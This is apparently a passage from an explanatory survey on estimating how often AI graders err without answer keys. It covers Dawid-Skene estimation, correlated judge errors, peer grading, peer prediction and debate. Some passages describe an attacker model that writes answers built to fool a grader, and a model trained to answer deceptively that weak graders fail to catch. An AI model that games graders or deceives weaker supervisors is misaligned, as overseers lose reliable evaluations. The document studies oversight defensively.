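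The second figure is often more realistic because people plant the faults they can think of. A strong AI system has probably already removed most of those from its work, leaving faults that nobody thought to plant.

An AI attacker can widen the range of answers used to test a grader. Roy and colleagues had a language model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Such an attacker sometimes writes a good answer by accident, so a second model checked each high-scoring answer without seeing its score or the attacker's plan. The researchers then calculated the share of attempts that both scored highly and violated the criterion.

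One study compared rubrics from six methods. Graders agreed with each other most when they used one method's rubrics but were hardest to fool when they used another's, and even then 30% of attempts to fool them succeeded. Rewriting one set of rubrics to close its gaps cut the success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% but hardly changed agreement between graders, so a developer who measured only agreement would have missed the improvement. The model that checked the answers used in these attempts can make mistakes too, so the answers are not guaranteed to be faulty.

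Planted errors can test a grader even on an argument that no expert can follow. For example, someone can reverse an inequality in one step of a long proof and see whether the grader marks that step as wrong. This measures only the false pass rate for that kind of error. Measuring the false fail rate requires work known to be sound, and nobody knows whether the original proof is sound.

### Working backwards from disagreement

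When two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts, one of them is wrong. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses such disagreements to estimate how often each grader is wrong, without knowing the right answers.

A simple version needs three graders, A, B and C, who make their errors independently and are equally accurate on good and bad work. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

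agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are their accuracies. The equation is easier to solve in terms of each grader's edge over guessing, which is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 0.9 gives an edge of 0.8, and guessing gives an edge of zero. The equation then becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = A's edge × B's edge

Suppose the three pairs agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of their edges |
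|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements, so the method must also assume that the graders are mostly right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI graders, chooses whichever of the two solutions agrees with the majority.

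Dawid and Skene's full method allows each grader a separate false pass rate and false fail rate. It starts with a guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority's, and calculates each grader's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to revise how likely each piece of work is to be good, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. With three graders there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of good work. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, but their frequencies must add up to one, so seven of them determine the eighth. That gives exactly as many figures as unknowns, with none left to test whether the graders' errors are independent.

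Now suppose that they aren't. On a fifth of cases all three graders are wrong together, perhaps because of a mistaken belief they share, and on the rest they behave as before. The agreements rise to about 0.79, 0.73 and 0.70, and the method gives:

| Grader | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The graders became less accurate, but their estimated accuracy rose. The method in effect measured how often each grader matches the panel's shared opinion, and in this example those rates are 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76.

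With a fourth grader, a developer can check whether every group of three that includes A gives the same estimate of A's accuracy, but this check is weak. If the fourth grader shares the same blind spot and is right on 60% of the other cases, the three estimates are 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88. All three are far above 0.72, and the developer could easily attribute the differences between them to chance.

In this example the method at least ranks the graders correctly. But the ranking can also be wrong when some graders are more similar to each other than to the rest. Suppose two graders are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and a third, independent grader is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the best grader's at 66%.

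### How often AI graders are wrong together

Whether Dawid and Skene's method is usable for AI graders therefore depends on how many mistakes they share. Two studies from 2026 express this as the number of independent graders that a panel is worth:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open models that chose the better of two responses. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent graders. At the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than five.

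*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 between graders' errors, which made its nine graders about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. If the nine gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were false.

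Choosing a varied panel of graders helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, graders that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

Two earlier studies suggest that better models share more errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different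 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other.

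Both studies relied on answer keys, and mistakes in the keys could cause some of this trend. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on questions with a wrong key, and they would give the same answer to each one. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, since question writers design them to attract people who make a particular mistake. Both effects make models look more alike than they are, but neither easily explains the whole gap between 33% and 60%.

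Shared errors distort grades directly when the grader has no official answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. A weaker model gained credit whenever it shared the marking model's mistakes, especially if the two came from the same company. A stronger model lost credit when it was right and the marking model was wrong. If the marking model were right on 80% of questions, a perfect system would score 80%.

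Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in nine AI graders that judged written answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

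These results seem to conflict with the low overlap between the errors of the best graders on RuVerBench, but the studies measured different things. Suppose that two graders each give 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, each is wrong on 100, and both are wrong on 30. Here are four ways to describe them:

| Measure | Used by | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases both got wrong, as a share of cases at least one got wrong | Peng and colleagues, probably | 18% | 5% |
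| Share of one grader's errors that the other repeats | Rao and Callison-Burch | 30% | 10% |
| Agreement beyond chance | Goel and colleagues, in a fuller form | 0.22 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Kim and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The last measure is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, which have only one wrong answer, but it works well for questions with several options. Because these graders have equal error rates, the third figure is also the correlation between their errors.

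If Peng and colleagues used the first measure, then at their graders' error rates the overlaps of 16% to 21% correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.2, which is about what *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found. The two studies may therefore have found about the same amount of dependence between graders' errors, even though Peng and colleagues call the errors surprisingly different and the other paper warns that agreement overstates the evidence.

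Rao and Callison-Burch reported much more repetition for the decision model Jev, partly because they looked at its most confident errors. When they counted all of Jev's errors, the share repeated was 9 to 34 points higher than expected if errors were independent, depending on the set of texts. Of the 72 confident errors with ratings from several people, 62 were ones on which those people had disagreed, so the human mark may not have been clearly right. For a second decision model, from another company, ordinary AI graders repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

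A correlation of 0.2 does not make agreement worthless. The two graders in the table agree on 860 of their 1,000 cases. If they are equally accurate, their error rate depends on the correlation the developer assumes:

| Assumed correlation between errors | Error rate implied by 86% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% |
| 0.4 | 13.5% |
| 0.6 | 22.6% |

At a correlation of 0.72, the same agreement could come from graders that do no better than guessing. A developer can measure the correlation on work people can check, then report a range of error rates for work they can't. This assumes shared errors are about as common on the harder work. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, but all their questions had known answers.

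### Peer grading in online courses

Online courses with thousands of students faced a similar problem in the early 2010s. Teachers could not mark all the work, so students marked each other's, and a program had to estimate which student markers were reliable. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) studied two runs of a Stanford course on designing websites, with about 7,200 students and 63,000 peer grades. Each student had to mark a practice submission correctly before marking other students' work.

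Normally a submission got the median of four classmates' marks. Piech and colleagues instead assumed that:

mark given = true mark + marker's bias + random error

The program estimates a student's bias as a marker by comparing their marks with other students' marks for the same work. If the student's marks average 8 points higher, the student is probably a generous marker, and the program lowers those marks. But the other students have biases too, so the program has to estimate all the biases and true marks together, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

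Each assignment included three to five submissions that staff had also marked. Every student unknowingly received one of these, so each got about 160 student marks. Piech and colleagues repeatedly drew four of those marks, estimated a grade from them and measured the typical error, in percentage points:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four marks | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Corrected for bias | 5.42 | 4.84 |
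| Best full model | 5.30 | 4.73 |

Correcting for bias produced nearly all the improvement. Estimating how consistent each marker was added little, because each student marked too few submissions for the program to measure this. In the second run the error fell by 26%, not the 31% stated in the paper.

However, the "true" mark in this test was the average student mark, not the staff mark. Piech and colleagues chose it because they thought students and staff differed mainly where the rubric was ambiguous. The test shows that four corrected marks predict the average mark from 160 students, but not whether that average was right. The model also assumes that biases average out to zero. If every student is 8 points too generous, no student stands out, so the model doesn't correct the error.

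Student markers tend to err in the same direction. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024), they were more generous than the instructor in almost every case. GPT-4's marks differed significantly from the instructor's when it had only an example answer, but not when it also had a rubric.

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, tested such methods against staff marks and got much worse results. At the University of Hamburg, 219 students worked in groups on 19 exercises. They then marked other groups' work using a sample solution and criteria, and teaching assistants also marked everything. On artificial data that fitted the model's assumptions, the best bias correction matched the average of nine marks with only four. On the real marks, no method improved satisfactorily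 on the plain average.

Students gave moderate or high marks to some submissions that the teaching assistants had given zero. Usually the solution was wrong and many of the student markers had missed the mistake. The model treats errors as differences in strictness plus random noise, but these students lacked the knowledge to see the mistake. Their marks agreed, as they would have for a correct solution. The marks of AI graders that miss the same mistake also agree.

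### Rewards for honest grading without a key

Student markers can also be careless. In the Stanford course, students who marked very quickly were less reliable and slightly too generous. A teacher can reward careful marking, but without the right marks the teacher can only compare students' marks with each other. Schemes that base rewards on this comparison are called peer prediction.

The simplest scheme gives a point whenever two markers agree. Suppose half the essays deserve a pass, and two students who read carefully are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 68% of essays, but would agree on 100% if they passed every essay without reading it.

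Better schemes subtract the agreement that the students' pass rates would produce by chance. Passing everything then earns 1 − 1 = 0 points per essay, and careful reading earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But if students all passed the longer half of the essays and failed the shorter half, they would always agree, though chance agreement would be only 0.50. They would earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points per essay by judging length alone.

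Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. A scheme that relies only on the markers' reports can't distinguish the quality it is meant to measure from a feature that all the markers can see with little effort. It therefore can't guarantee that honest marking earns every marker the highest reward, unless its designer already knows how honest marks would be distributed.

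Their alternative is to have trusted markers check a random share of the essays, reward students for matching those marks, and give a fixed reward for the rest. Suppose that reading an essay properly takes effort equivalent to one point, that a match with a teacher earns 20 points, and that the teacher, like a careful student, is right 80% of the time. Careful reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 68%, which is worth 3.6 points per check, so students do best by reading carefully if teachers check more than 28% of essays. Gao and colleagues showed that spot checks alone need fewer trusted marks than spot checks combined with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined. But the method still needs at least a few trusted marks, so it can't be used if nobody can supply them.

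Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller model predicts one model's answer before and after seeing another's. An answer earns credit for improving the prediction:

score = log(probability of the other answer after seeing this one) − log(probability before)

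If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is about 0.92. The score depends only on how much one answer helps the small model predict the others, so the model doesn't have to be able to identify the right answer. Qiu and colleagues compare this to a person who has solved a tricky problem and can often guess where others will go wrong.

The researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. A model with only 135 million parameters supplied the predictions, and nobody used the answer key until the final check. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI grader with 7 billion parameters did. In a separate test, ordinary AI graders were worse than guessing at telling honest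 from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

These are the most encouraging results for a weak grader of strong work, but they depend on how the other models answer. In the training experiment, the researchers told only one of four copies of the model to deceive, so most of the answers the small model predicted were honest. The mathematical guarantee covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely open. Gao and colleagues' objection also applies, because models trained on this score might settle on any feature that makes their answers predictable. A misconception shared by all the models would also make their answers easy to predict. The method only ranks answers or models against each other, so it doesn't give a grader's error rate.

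### Help for a weaker judge

Another approach is to give the judge better evidence. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Suppose they disagree about whether the second-last-item function solves the programming exercise, which asks for the second-largest distinct number. One argues that the function handles repeated values correctly. The other replies that for the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5, when the right answer is 3. The judge can settle the dispute by running the function once, without understanding its code.

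Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent. The opponent must also detect the fault in the claim. If both systems miss it, neither raises it, so shared errors undermine debate just as they undermine Dawid and Skene's method.

Researchers test such methods by asking people who lack the knowledge to answer a question to work out the answer with an AI system's help. They consult an expert's answer only afterwards, to check the result. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic did this with exam questions and with questions about long texts that participants had little time to read, using answer keys in place of experts. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

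In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without one. Judges that were weaker language models were right 76% and 48% of the time. But the judges in this study lacked information rather than ability. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had solid evidence they could understand. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge could not see the source text. Otherwise it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

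The same design can test a weak model as a teacher. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the labels of smaller ones, across 15 language tasks, and kept the right answers back for the final test:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on those labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on the right answers | 86.3% |

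The smaller models had first learned each task from correct answers, so they started ahead. The larger models still surpassed them, even though about a fifth of the labels were probably wrong. The larger models gained more on tasks where their answers had initially differed more from the smaller models' answers. This suggests that a developer should choose a weak supervisor partly because its mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises.

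A trial of this kind tests a procedure, not the marks it later gives to work that the experts can't judge. To rely on those marks, a developer has to assume that the procedure keeps working as the gap between judge and system widens. The developer can partly test this assumption by repeating the trial with weaker judges or harder questions. If accuracy stays near 88% as the gap grows, there is some reason to expect similar accuracy at a slightly wider gap. If it falls from 88% to 80% and then 65%, it is likely to fall further. Accuracy can drop below chance when the stronger system is trying to deceive, as it did for Qiu and colleagues' graders.

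A developer can also record the grader's verdicts now and check a few of them once the answers are known, instead of relying on experts. Some work that nobody can judge today will become checkable, such as a forecast whose date arrives or a long argument that someone later turns into a computer-checked proof. These trusted marks will come mostly from questions that resolve quickly or suit a formal proof, so the grader's error rate on the rest could be quite different. The developer will probably also have replaced the grader by the time the marks arrive.
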